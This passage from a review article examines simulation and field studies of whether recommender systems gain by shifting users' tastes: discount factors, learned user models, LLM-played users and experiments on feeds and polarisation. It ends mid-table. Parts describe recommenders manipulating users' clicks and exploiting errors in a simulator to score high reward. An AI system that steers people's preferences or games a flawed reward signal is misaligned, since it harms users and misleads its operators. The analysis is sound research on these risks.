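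In the simulations, more sensitive users changed faster. The recommender also led users to a rare type of content that suited them, even when only one item in a thousand was of that type. It did so through ordinary items that resembled the rare type. This required no planning by the recommender, because each small correction made slightly more of the rare content look suitable.

The proof depends heavily on how the model defines the user. Her true preference is the system's estimate plus a push in the same direction, so it stays stronger than the estimate however often the system corrects it. If the push went the other way, the same equation would shrink her preferences toward indifference, as long as each correction was small. Real users may not always react in the assumed direction. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a trial at Facebook, in which showing people less borderline nudity raised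 their interactions by up to 2 per cent.

### When tastes push back

An appendix by Jiang and colleagues shows how much can depend on the sign of one number. Each time the user sees an item, her interest m in it becomes

(1 + k)m + b

where k and b are constants. If k is positive, her interest almost always grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k, no matter how the recommender chooses items. With b at 0.05 and a starting interest of 2, 20 showings raise her interest to 16.3 when k is 0.1, but reduce it to 0.68 when k is −0.1.

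In the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues, clicking on an item seems to raise the user's interest in it in some cases and lower it in others. The published range for the step sizes is −0.01 to 0.01, so about half of them should be negative. With a negative step, the user loses interest in an item when she clicks on it and gains interest when she ignores it. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but their theorem requires strong interests to keep growing, and with a negative step they shrink.

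Assuming that users tire of half the content hardly changes the results for recommenders that optimize for clicks, because they quickly settle on the five items in which interest is reinforced most strongly. These users can still end up with extreme tastes, since the recommender will concentrate on the other half of the content. A finding that people get bored with many things would therefore not rule out drift.

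If users instead get bored with every kind of article, including their favourite, a myopic recommender can get fewer clicks than one that alternates. Suppose the strong left reader clicks 40 per cent of left-wing articles if the previous article was something else, but only 20 per cent if it was also left-wing. She clicks 10 per cent of everything else. A myopic recommender always shows her left-wing articles, because 20 per cent is still more than 10, and gets an average of 6.2 clicks in 30 recommendations. Alternating left-wing articles with others would get an average of 7.5.

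A long-horizon recommender would learn to alternate, showing the user the other articles because of how they change her later clicks. By definition, it would be steering her. Her feed would also be more varied than the one the myopic recommender provides. If users follow this rule, anyone worried about narrow feeds should prefer the longer horizon.

### Users who choose for themselves or leave

The simulated users described so far respond only to what a recommender shows them. *Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) simulates users who can ignore the recommendations. A user's resistance is the probability that she picks from the whole catalogue instead of the recommended list. Her inertia is the probability that, when she does use the list, she chooses by the system's scores rather than her own tastes. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests items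 that similar users have consumed, and is not trained to plan ahead.

In one simulation, 2,000 users each made 100 choices from a catalogue that was half harmful and half neutral. Consumption changed most when resistance was zero and inertia was complete, but the users' tastes stayed fixed throughout. A platform's operators would see a drift toward different content in these users' consumption records and could easily mistake it for a shift in preferences.

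The tests cover only fairly compliant users. Resistance went no higher than 0.1 and inertia no lower than 0.5, so the system's scores determined between 45 and 100 per cent of choices. The results don't show how much influence a recommender has over people who mostly search for what they want.

The mix of users mattered at least as much as their habits. Coppolillo and colleagues divided users by whether they had consumed little harmful content, mostly harmful content, or an amount in between. The recommender changed consumption substantially when 90 per cent of users were in the middle group, and hardly at all when the three groups were equal in size. Users in the middle group have something in common with both other groups, which lets the system recommend to one what the other consumes. Two people with identical tastes and habits can therefore get different feeds if the other users of their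 service differ. This effect cannot appear in a simulation that trains a recommender on one user at a time.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models a user who can also leave. She is herself a reinforcement learner who combines habit with planning, and she chooses between healthy activities, waiting and using social media. Each short visit has an even chance of turning into a long one, which can have unpleasant after-effects. The recommender gains a point when she accepts an item and loses one when she refuses. It keeps a running average of these responses and doesn't look further ahead.

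When the recommender was built only to maximise engagement, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted, meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually stopped using the platform. The researchers set how addictive the content was, so the same recommender produced opposite results depending on what they assumed about the user. As these users left, people prone to addiction would also make up a growing share of those who remained.

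Livella and colleagues also added a second module that is rewarded when users stay away. This module reduced addiction, but many users then left altogether. Training the two modules together made moderate use more stable. Since the original recommender was already myopic, shortening its horizon would not have helped these users.

### How far ahead the recommender looks

An incentive to steer users has no effect if training gives too little weight to later reward. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) trained two deep Q-learning recommenders with a discount factor of 0.5. As the simulated users consumed items, their strong interests were more likely to grow and their weak ones were more likely to fade. Users also had limited time, and high-quality items restored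 some of it, so a recommender that gave enough weight to later reward could gain by sometimes choosing a high-quality item over one that closely matched the user's interests.

Neither recommender learned to do this. The average quality of their recommendations stayed between about 0.67 and 0.68, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for random choices. Pantea concludes that both behaved myopically, although they used reinforcement learning and the users' interests were changing.

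With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward seven recommendations away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. The strong left reader shows what that does to an incentive. Over 30 recommendations, the value of p at which polarising her breaks even depends on the discount factor as follows:

| Discount factor | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.026 |
| 0.99 | 1.030 |
| 0.9 | 1.087 |
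| 0.5 | 1.75 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a discount factor of 0.999. At 0.9, their average polarisation factor of 1.055 would no longer be enough to make polarising the simulated user worthwhile. A recommender's designers may therefore remove the incentive to polarise users without meaning to, by choosing a moderate discount factor.

The thesis is weaker evidence about discounting than it seems, because higher quality added little viewing time. With average values for the user's settings, an item of quality 0.67 gives back about 7.5 per cent of the time spent on it, and a perfect item about 11 per cent. Showing only perfect items would lengthen total viewing by only about 4 per cent, and those items might match the user's interests less well. Pantea reports results only for a discount factor of 0.5 and recommends trying others. Without those results, it is impossible to tell whether the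 recommenders ignored quality because of heavy discounting or because quality made so little difference to viewing time.

### What survives a change of rule

The most robust result is that a recommender can change tastes without planning ahead. It holds for Krueger and colleagues' news readers, for Carroll and colleagues' users on a circle, and in the models by Jiang and colleagues, Kalimeris and colleagues, and Dean and Morgenstern. These models have little in common mathematically, but in all of them serving a user's present tastes strengthens those tastes, or at least makes other tastes less worth having. The result fails when only unwelcome content changes people, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, because a recommender that serves present tastes soon stops showing such content.

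Random items also change tastes in most of these models, often in a direction that isn't neutral. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, they lead to the same extremes as personalised items, but more slowly. For the rule they use, Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that the population eventually splits into two opposite camps if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. Personalised feeds can instead let users settle on many different items. Penalising departures from the natural preference shift would therefore favour polarisation under this rule.

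Holding a user's taste in place requires a carefully chosen mixture of items. Suppose her taste lies midway between two items, each 30 degrees away. Showing either one repeatedly would draw her taste to it, but showing both equally often, in random order, holds her taste near the middle, provided she becomes less impressionable over time. She then values each item at about 0.87, whereas her value for a single repeated item would approach 1, so holding her taste in place gives up about 13 per cent of the possible engagement. If the items are 60 degrees away on each side, the same mixture drives her taste away from the middle. Dean and Morgenstern's method therefore needs a rich enough collection of items and either knowledge or an estimate of the user's initial taste.

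The most profitable policy may polarise users, protect them from moderating influences, narrow their interests or give them more variety, depending on the rule assumed for their behaviour. The sequence of profiling, polarising and serving arises under a rule in which opposing content hardens views and harder views bring more clicks. It did not appear in Sparr's simulation, where harder views bring no extra clicks. A longer horizon is not always worse for users, as the example of the bored reader shows.

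Whether steering benefits the recommender depends on numerical values as well as on the rule, as the break-even formula for the strong left reader shows. A simulation with the right rule can therefore still lead to the wrong conclusion about incentives if tastes change ten times faster in it than they do in people.

The most useful sensitivity tests vary the speed of change, the length of the run and the discount factor. Kasirzadeh and Evans report no runs that vary any of these. According to the calculation for the strong left reader, the recommender would no longer gain from polarising her if the factor for the speed of change were 1.02, if runs had a length of ten at their average factor, or if the discount factor were 0.9. Each prediction could be tested on an ordinary computer, since their recommender is a small table. A harder test would let opposing articles soften some readers and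 harden others, because the recommender would then have to learn which kind of reader it had before it could gain from polarising her.

Krueger and colleagues examined how the relative speeds of changing loyalty and changing interests affect their result, but not what happens when people tire of a topic. In their main comparison, Carroll and colleagues fix the weight that users give their old tastes at 0.9 and the length of a run at ten picks, and they do not vary where on the circle of tastes users choose most consistently. If users chose equally consistently everywhere, no taste would be easier to serve than another, so any remaining difference in drift between the long-horizon and myopic recommenders would have to come from something else.

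## Users fitted to data and users played by language models

Researchers wrote the rules compared above by hand, and the choice of rule largely determined whether a recommender benefited from steering users' preferences. Some simulators instead fit their users to records of what people clicked or bought, and others use a language model to play the user. Both methods replace some hand-written rules, but the rule for how tastes change is the hardest to infer from data.

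### Inferring tastes from feeds and picks

Carroll and colleagues built a learned user model, a simulated user fitted to interaction records, to forecast how deploying a new recommender would change users' tastes. They had 10,000 histories of ten recommendations each, and used 7,500 to train the model and 2,500 to check it. The histories contain only the feeds that users saw and the items they picked, which a real platform would also have.

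The model is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. At each step, it reads the history so far and outputs a probability for every taste the user might now have. The choice model turns these probabilities into a prediction of her next pick:

P(pick x from feed s) = Σ P(pick x from feed s, given taste u) × P(taste u, given the history)

where the sum runs over all possible tastes u. Training adjusts the transformer to make the recorded picks more probable. It never sees a taste, so it can only learn which tastes would account for the picks.

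To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program runs the recommender to choose a feed, draws the user's pick from the predicted probabilities, adds the feed and the pick to the history, and repeats. The average of many runs predicts how the population's tastes would change. The researcher no longer has to write rules for how users' tastes change, because the transformer has learned how the inferred tastes change as a history grows.

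### Why the choice model remains an assumption

The researcher still has to supply the choice model, because different tastes can produce the same picks. Suppose a user picks the better of two items 73 per cent of the time in January and 98 per cent of the time in March. Under the logit rule, her preferences may have shifted, with the difference in value between the items rising from 1 to 4 while her consistency β stayed at 1. Or the difference may have stayed at 1 while β rose from 1 to 4, so that she likes the same things as before but chooses more carefully. Further records of choices between these two items could not show which explanation is correct.

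Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model and the dynamics together. The standard algorithm for this requires that tastes change linearly and that the number of hidden variables be known in advance, and they expect neither condition to hold for people. They point out that assuming only a choice model is still an improvement on earlier studies of preference shift, which also assumed the dynamics.

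Even the correct choice model may not be enough to infer a user's taste, since different beliefs about that taste can predict the same picks. This caused no trouble in the experiment, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the form of the transformer's output, a mixture of four bell-shaped curves around a circle. That form suits the simulated users, whose tastes lie on that circle, but nobody knows what form would suit real users.

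They also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the transformer incorrect values of β. Its estimates of tastes remained nearly as good, although larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted picks less accurately, so a platform could compare candidate choice models by how accurately they predict picks. This comparison cannot distinguish between two choice models that predict the same picks from different tastes.

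Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, note that, in general, if observations cannot identify a model's form, they cannot determine its parameters either. They add that a simulator needs a model that fully specifies how users react. Anyone who simulates changing tastes therefore has to make assumptions about users that click records cannot confirm.

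### A test on users whose tastes are known

The learned model predicted the next taste about as well as an exact calculation from the true rules. It also reproduced the drift toward 80 degrees that random items cause. This drift was fairly easy to forecast because in half of the histories the recommender showed equal shares of everything 80 per cent of the time.

Forecasting the effect of long-horizon recommenders was harder. The table compares the learned model's estimates with the true values. As in the test of the penalty, the sum adds engagement, the value of the same picks judged by users' initial tastes, and their value judged by users' natural tastes.

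| Long-horizon recommender | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalised | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

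Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, as the true values do. A platform using the estimates to decide which of the two to deploy would have chosen correctly.

The learned model still overrated the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users, with a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33. It scored the picks 4.50 too high on initial and natural tastes and 1.91 too low on engagement. It therefore missed much of the harm that steering did by those two standards of taste, and much of what the recommender gained from it. Dropping the penalty raises engagement by 2.21 with the true users but by only 0.16 according to the learned model, so a researcher who relied on the model would find almost no incentive to steer.

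The records probably explain this. In the half of the histories with more varied feeds, the recommender drew each feed at random from 72 types, regardless of earlier feeds. Even in that half, the chance that all ten feeds were centred within 30 degrees of the taste at 270 degrees is less than one in ten million. The transformer therefore had to extrapolate to predict how users respond to sustained pressure in one direction. Carroll and colleagues hope that real records, collected under many different policies, would cover more cases. But a platform that has never steered its users will have few records of how they respond to it.

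The records and the true users also came from the same hand-written program. The test therefore shows that the method can partly recover a known rule from 7,500 histories, but it gives no evidence about whether people follow that rule. On a real platform, researchers could check only the method's predictions of what users pick.

### When a recommender trains inside a simulator

A recommender trained on a learned model of users can exploit the model's errors. Training favors policies with high simulated reward, and a policy's simulated reward can be high because the policy is good or because the simulator overrates it. Suppose 100 policies would each get ten clicks from real users, and a simulator estimates their clicks with random errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 clicks, but the policy that received it will still get only ten from real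 users.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can lead simulated users into situations that the records don't cover, where the errors are largest. A recommender might find that some odd sequence of items makes simulated users love everything, only because the records don't show how anyone responds to such a sequence. The recommender would have learned to steer the simulator, but the same sequence might annoy real people.

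In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained on the learned user model score higher than their counterparts trained on the true users when both are evaluated in that model, but lower when both are evaluated with the true users. Without the penalty, the recommender trained on the learned model has an estimated engagement of 6.49 in that model, against 5.58 for its counterpart. With the true users, the figures are 6.40 and 7.49. The sums for the two penalised recommenders reverse in the same way, so the learned model did not preserve the ranking of all four recommenders.

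This is a mild case, since the estimate of 6.49 is only 0.09 too high. The same recommender's sum is 3.81 too high, but 3.31 of that is forecasting error about natural tastes, which its training did not reward. With only six feeds and ten steps, the recommender also had little room to find sequences that exploit the model. A recommender with millions of items and a longer horizon would have much more room.

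### Mirror: more clicks on things people did not want

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) ask whether recommendation algorithms get more clicks by serving users' tastes or by exploiting their weaknesses. Their test framework, Mirror, first shows a simulated user each item on its own, records her probability of clicking it, and treats the items with the highest probabilities as her favourites. Recommenders then train on records of her behaviour and interact with her. If clicks rise while the share of clicks on favourites falls, Zhu and colleagues count this as manipulation, whether or not anyone intended it.

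This pattern can arise without any change in taste. In a hand-written test, a traveller chooses between a slow, cheap option (time 0.8, price 0.2) and a fast, expensive one (time 0.1, price 0.8). She tries to minimise regret, which is the total amount by which an option is slower or more expensive than each of the others. The slow option has a regret of 0.7 and the fast one 0.6, so she leans toward the fast one. If the page also shows an option that is slower and more expensive than the slow one (time 1.0, price 0.4), the fast option's regret rises to 1.0 while the slow option's stays at 0.7, so she now leans toward the slow one.

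Zhu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a user model fitted to records of 35,000 search queries. A recommender that tried every order of five results and kept the most clickable one got clicks on 23.2 per cent of results, compared with 19.6 per cent for one that ranked them by the user's initial preferences. The share of clicks on favourites was 55 per cent under the first recommender and 84 per cent under the second. Trained algorithms had much smaller effects. SetRank, which accounts for how the items on a page affect each other, got clicks on 20.3 per cent of results, and 73 per cent of those clicks were on favourites. For DeepFM, which scores each item separately, the figures were 20.1 and 75 per cent. Each simulated user saw single pages, so the experiment tests how the order of results affects clicks and cannot detect a change in taste.

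Another experiment does follow users over time, using a click model fitted to records from games by the Chinese company NetEase. It scores preference shift by comparing each user's ranking of her favourite items before and after, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for completely different ones. BERT4Rec recommends items based on a user's history, and one version also uses her latest clicks.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Preference shift |
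|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial preferences | 43.8% | 100.0% | 0.65 |
| BERT4Rec without recent clicks | 45.7% | 69.5% | 0.76 |
| BERT4Rec with recent clicks | 49.5% | 61.1% | 0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on the click model | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |

The two versions of BERT4Rec learned from data that the reinforcement learning recommender had collected. When Zhu and colleagues mixed in more data from the recommender that ranks by initial preferences, the advantage of using recent clicks shrank and then reversed. An algorithm can therefore learn a manipulative pattern from an earlier system's data without any long-horizon training itself.

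The preference shifts are harder to interpret. The recommender that ranks by initial preferences already produces a shift of 0.65, and reinforcement learning adds only 0.12. Some of the shift may also involve no change in taste, because the simulated user is a network that predicts clicks from past clicks. Suppose half of all players click on 80 per cent of the swords they see, the other half click on 20 per cent, and nobody's taste changes. A good click model starts by predicting a 50 per cent chance of a click for every player. It then predicts 68 per cent after one click, or 32 per cent after one refusal. Mirror would record this as a change in preferences, although only the model's estimate of the player's type has changed.

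Averaging over users helps to separate learning about individuals from drift in their tastes. In this example, the average prediction stays at 50 per cent because the changes cancel out. Carroll and colleagues plot the average belief about a whole population's tastes, so learning about individuals should not look like drift in their plots. Mirror's measure gives the size of each user's change but not its direction, so the changes cannot cancel out.

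The users in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were networks fitted to people's records, and a recommender could get more clicks from these networks by showing fewer of their initial favourites. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users can be manipulated in sequential recommendations", but whether the people behind the records would respond the same way depends on how well the click model predicts their behaviour under recommenders they never encountered.

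### Simulators that start from purchase records

Even when a simulation starts from real purchases, its users' later behaviour is simulated. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of volunteers in the United States in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They reported that retraining recommenders on the purchases they influence makes each person's purchases more diverse but concentrates overall demand on fewer items.

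A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, reversed the finding about individuals. The team added listening records from the music service Last.fm and followed each simulation over 24 months. At the end, people who took more of their choices from recommendations often had more diverse consumption, most clearly on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual diversity fell over time. The team calls the apparent increase illusory because it came from comparing the final results of different simulations.

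The decline in diversity may not be due to recommenders either. Barlacchi and colleagues varied the share of choices taken from recommendations between 0 and 100 per cent, and report that diversity fell at every level. At 0 per cent the recommender has no influence, so the decline there must come from the users' choice rule or the way the study measures diversity.

That choice rule is hand-written. Each user draws up a list with 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items that she has often chosen before and 20 per cent items new to her. She then values each item at

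V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

where s is the item's popularity, c is her average number of interactions, G measures how concentrated her past choices are, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. Since c is the same for every item, it has no effect on which one she picks. Nothing else in the formula represents her liking for a particular item, so her own tastes enter only through the list. The more concentrated her choices become, the more weight she gives to popularity, which can concentrate them further.

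The real records determine how people start in the simulation, how many items they choose each day and how readily they explore. The records also cover the two years being simulated, so researchers could compare the simulated decline in diversity with what the same people actually bought and listened to.

### Users played by language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people describe their tastes, so it can play a user without a formula for how that user chooses. In *SUBER* (2024), Corecco, Piatti and colleagues used one to create a training environment for recommenders. The language model Vicuna first generated fictional users, each with an age, a job, a hobby, and genres they like and dislike. When the recommender suggests a film, a language model takes the user's description and most relevant past ratings as input and gives the film a score from 1 to 10,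 which the recommender receives as its reward.

Tastes can change in SUBER in two ways. First, the program adds random noise to the scores before storing them, to represent interests that change over time. This noise has no direction, so by itself it gives a recommender no way to steer tastes. Second, the stored ratings influence later scores. If a user has rated three horror films highly, the language model may rate the next one higher, but it may only be inferring that she has liked horror all along. Mirror's click model has the same ambiguity.

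Corecco and colleagues evaluate their simulator, SUBER, with sanity checks and case studies. Of the seven simulators for recommender research they list, including SUBER, only two had been tested on a live platform. A live test can show that a recommender trained in a simulator also gets clicks from people, but not that simulated users' tastes change as real users' do, since a recommender can succeed by serving the tastes people already have.

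In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that most simulated users based on language models produce plausible single responses but do not capture fatigue or shifting preferences. Their simulated user has three hidden quantities between 0 and 1, called cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (roughly, how well the user's consumption fits their self-image). After each item, cognitive reserve changes by 0.35 times the difference between the item's appeal and the fatigue it causes. If the appeal is 0.3 and the fatigue 0.7, a reserve of 0.5 falls to 0.36. The other two quantities move 35 per cent of the way toward a target that depends on the item.

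Zhang and colleagues also write the user dynamics by hand, and combine them with a language model. They base the dynamics on psychological ideas such as satiation, but describe the exact formulas as computational choices, not psychological laws.

They compared 500 people with 500 simulated users on the same interface. The people clicked on 30.0 per cent of recommendations and the simulated users on 29.6 per cent. Removing the simulated users' memory of earlier interactions lowered their rate to 27.8 per cent, and removing their user profiles as well lowered it to 25.0 per cent. Matching an average is a weak test, since clicking at random 30 per cent of the time would also match it. The simulated users also came close to the people on two measures of how well the recommendations matched held-out choices.

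A stricter test used film records from 500 users, with ten decisions each. PsyBer-Agent matched the recorded decision 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 to 25.4 per cent for four earlier simulators published between 2023 and 2025. The correlation between how often simulated and real users chose each film was 0.31 for PsyBer-Agent and between 0.14 and 0.28 for the others. These simulators partly reflect people's choices, but in a long simulation each new choice would depend on many earlier ones that the real user would not have made.

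Both tests check choices. To check the hidden quantities, Zhang and colleagues ran real click records through their own formulas and compared the results with the values in the simulation. They state that agreement shows the simulated user follows the formulas consistently but does not establish psychological validity.

The comparison with 500 people also used the same recommender and the same lists of items for both groups, so it cannot show whether simulated users would change as people do under a different recommender, which a study of steering depends on. A better test would give groups of people different feeds for several weeks, give each group's simulated counterparts the same feed, and then offer everyone the same set of items. If the feeds changed people's choices, they should change the simulated users' choices in the same direction and by about as much.

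## What experiments on people show about the assumed dynamics

Each rule for how simulated users' tastes change is also a claim about people, which researchers can test by showing different content to randomly assigned groups and measuring how the groups differ afterward. Several such experiments, some with thousands of participants, found much smaller and slower changes than the simulations assume. Most of them, however, measured political opinions rather than the tastes and clicks that the simulations model.

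### Opposing views and hardened opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans's idea that opposing articles harden readers' views comes from a field experiment on Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without disclosing its political slant. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Participants gave their views on ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

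Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports hardening only among Republicans, while the simulator applies it equally to left-wing and right-wing readers.

Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the account's tweets, but only 53 people did so. This estimate is probably too high because it is calculated as if the whole effect came from them, although others also followed the account and saw its tweets.

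The simulated rule changes clicks, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also did not establish why Republicans' views hardened. They may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the prominent people being retweeted, rather than to the opposing views themselves. In the simulator, only opposing articles have any effect.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that field experiments showing people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. Bail and colleagues themselves cite two earlier studies that failed to replicate a related effect, in which people hold a false belief more firmly after reading a correction.

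Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much shorter test in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran three experiments in which people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site recommended four others. For some participants, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and for the rest, two did.

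People with firm views always started with a video from their own side, so those with balanced recommendations were offered more opposing videos than those with one-sided recommendations. They did not end up with more extreme views, which suggests that opposing content does not harden views quickly. The only significant difference in policy views among people with firm views was that, in one experiment, conservatives with one-sided recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative than those with balanced recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

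### Familiarity and interest

Krueger and colleagues model a news service in which a reader's interest in a topic rises whenever an article on it appears at the top. They justify this with the illusory truth effect, which concerns belief, not interest. Someone who has seen a false story about a celebrity several times may come to think it true without wanting to read more about celebrities.

The mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more once it is familiar, is closer to what the rule assumes. But laboratory studies of it typically measure liking for the same thing people saw before, such as a face or an unfamiliar symbol. A news feed mostly shows new articles on old topics, so the rule also assumes that liking spreads from one article to others on the same topic.

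Liu and colleagues have some evidence on that spread, because they randomly assigned the first video shown to people with moderate views. When later recommendations were balanced, moderates who started with a conservative video were as likely to choose liberal videos as those who started with a liberal one. When recommendations were one-sided, moderates who started with a conservative video chose fewer liberal videos, but the site also offered them fewer. The first video therefore seems to have affected later choices by changing which videos the site offered, with no sign that it changed people's interests.

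However, one video is very little exposure. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, one showing adds only 0.003 to a reader's interest, which this experiment could not have detected. The result is evidence mainly against rules under which a single item changes tastes a lot.

In the same data, people with firm views watched 4 to 5 percentage points more from their own side than they would have by choosing at random. If someone picks her own side 55 per cent of the time from a balanced list, and values items from that side at 1 and others at 0, her consistency β in the logit choice model is about 0.2. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, β has peaks of 1 and 4, which would give 73 and 98 per cent. Participants could not always tell a video's slant from its thumbnail, so their choices might be more consistent where the slant is obvious.

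### Convenient tastes and gradual steps

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users adopt tastes that they expect their future feeds to satisfy. The experiments described here do not test this assumption. Participants on the imitation YouTube site knew they would soon leave it, so they had no reason to acquire a taste for what it recommended. A direct test would give two groups the same narrow feed, telling one that it is permanent and the other that it will last a week. The first group's tastes should change more if people choose tastes to suit the feed they expect, whereas both groups' tastes should change equally if exposure alone is responsible.

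Liu and colleagues tested whether raising the extremity of content in steps works better than keeping it constant. Sparr's recommender used such steps when only clicks on extreme articles counted. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,032 people for a fourth experiment, in which participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase had no detectable effect on anyone's views. Moderates who watched a liberal series had somewhat different views afterward from those who watched a conservative one, so the videos could persuade people to some extent.

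### Ratings that pull on judgement

Some services show a predicted rating next to each item. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that these predictions pull people's own ratings toward the number shown, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). A researcher who inferred tastes from ratings could mistake this anchoring effect for a preference shift.

Anchoring has a lasting effect only if it changes the viewer's opinion and not just her rating. Suppose she thinks films of a certain kind deserve 3 stars, the site predicts 5, and she gives the first one 4. If only her rating changed, the site will predict 4 for the next such film and she will give it 3.5, then 3.25 to the one after, so the error shrinks toward zero. If her opinion moved to 4, the shift lasts because she now agrees with the site. Asking her to rate the films again later, with no prediction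 on the screen, would show whether her opinion had changed.

Neither case leads to the runaway growth in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, where the user's preference always goes beyond the system's estimate. An anchor pulls a judgement toward the prediction but not past it. The finding is therefore good evidence that recommendations can distort the data a recommender learns from, but weak support for that model.

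### Switching real feeds on and off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of a random group of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. In another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

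Switching off an algorithm may be a poor way to find out what it did when it was first switched on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions. In 2023 they assigned active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

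Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. People who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A recommender can thus have a lasting effect by changing which accounts people follow, but the main simulations don't include a list of followed accounts.

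The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently from the rest because of other traits. They were slightly older and more often had a degree, though a difference in reactions remained after adjusting for such measured traits.

The engagement result is weak evidence that steering users' preferences increases engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so people may have used X more simply because the posts were more appealing. The algorithm also promoted conservative content to supporters of both parties, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender infers each reader's side and pushes her further toward it.

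### Hostility without a clear gain in engagement

Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change to feeds on X in a study of 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For a week, it moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

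Seeing fewer of these posts raised average warmth toward the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compare each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks the result helps reconcile the earlier findings, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator records which side an article comes from but not how hostile it is, so it may leave out the feature that matters most.

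Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can make people more hostile, but not whether a platform would gain from doing so. People shown more hostile posts liked 5.5 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.5 per cent in the control group. If that difference is real, it would be valuable to a platform.

Even a clear increase in engagement would have been ambiguous, because the groups were seeing different posts when the researchers measured it. To find out whether participants had become more profitable to serve, the researchers would have to put both groups back on the same kind of feed and compare their clicks.

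*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to the feedback loop in the simulations, because hundreds of people in its experiments used rankings that changed in response to their activity. The paper concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings both amplify extremism and polarisation. But these rankings follow popularity, so the experiments don't test a recommender that has learned to give up clicks now for more clicks later.

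### How much faster simulated users change

The table gives the main effects on attitudes. For Liu and colleagues, it gives the effect of one-sided recommendations.

| Experiment | Participants | Exposure | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 1,239 in the analysis | One month | Policy views, seven-point scale | Republicans 0.12 more conservative, Democrats no clear change |
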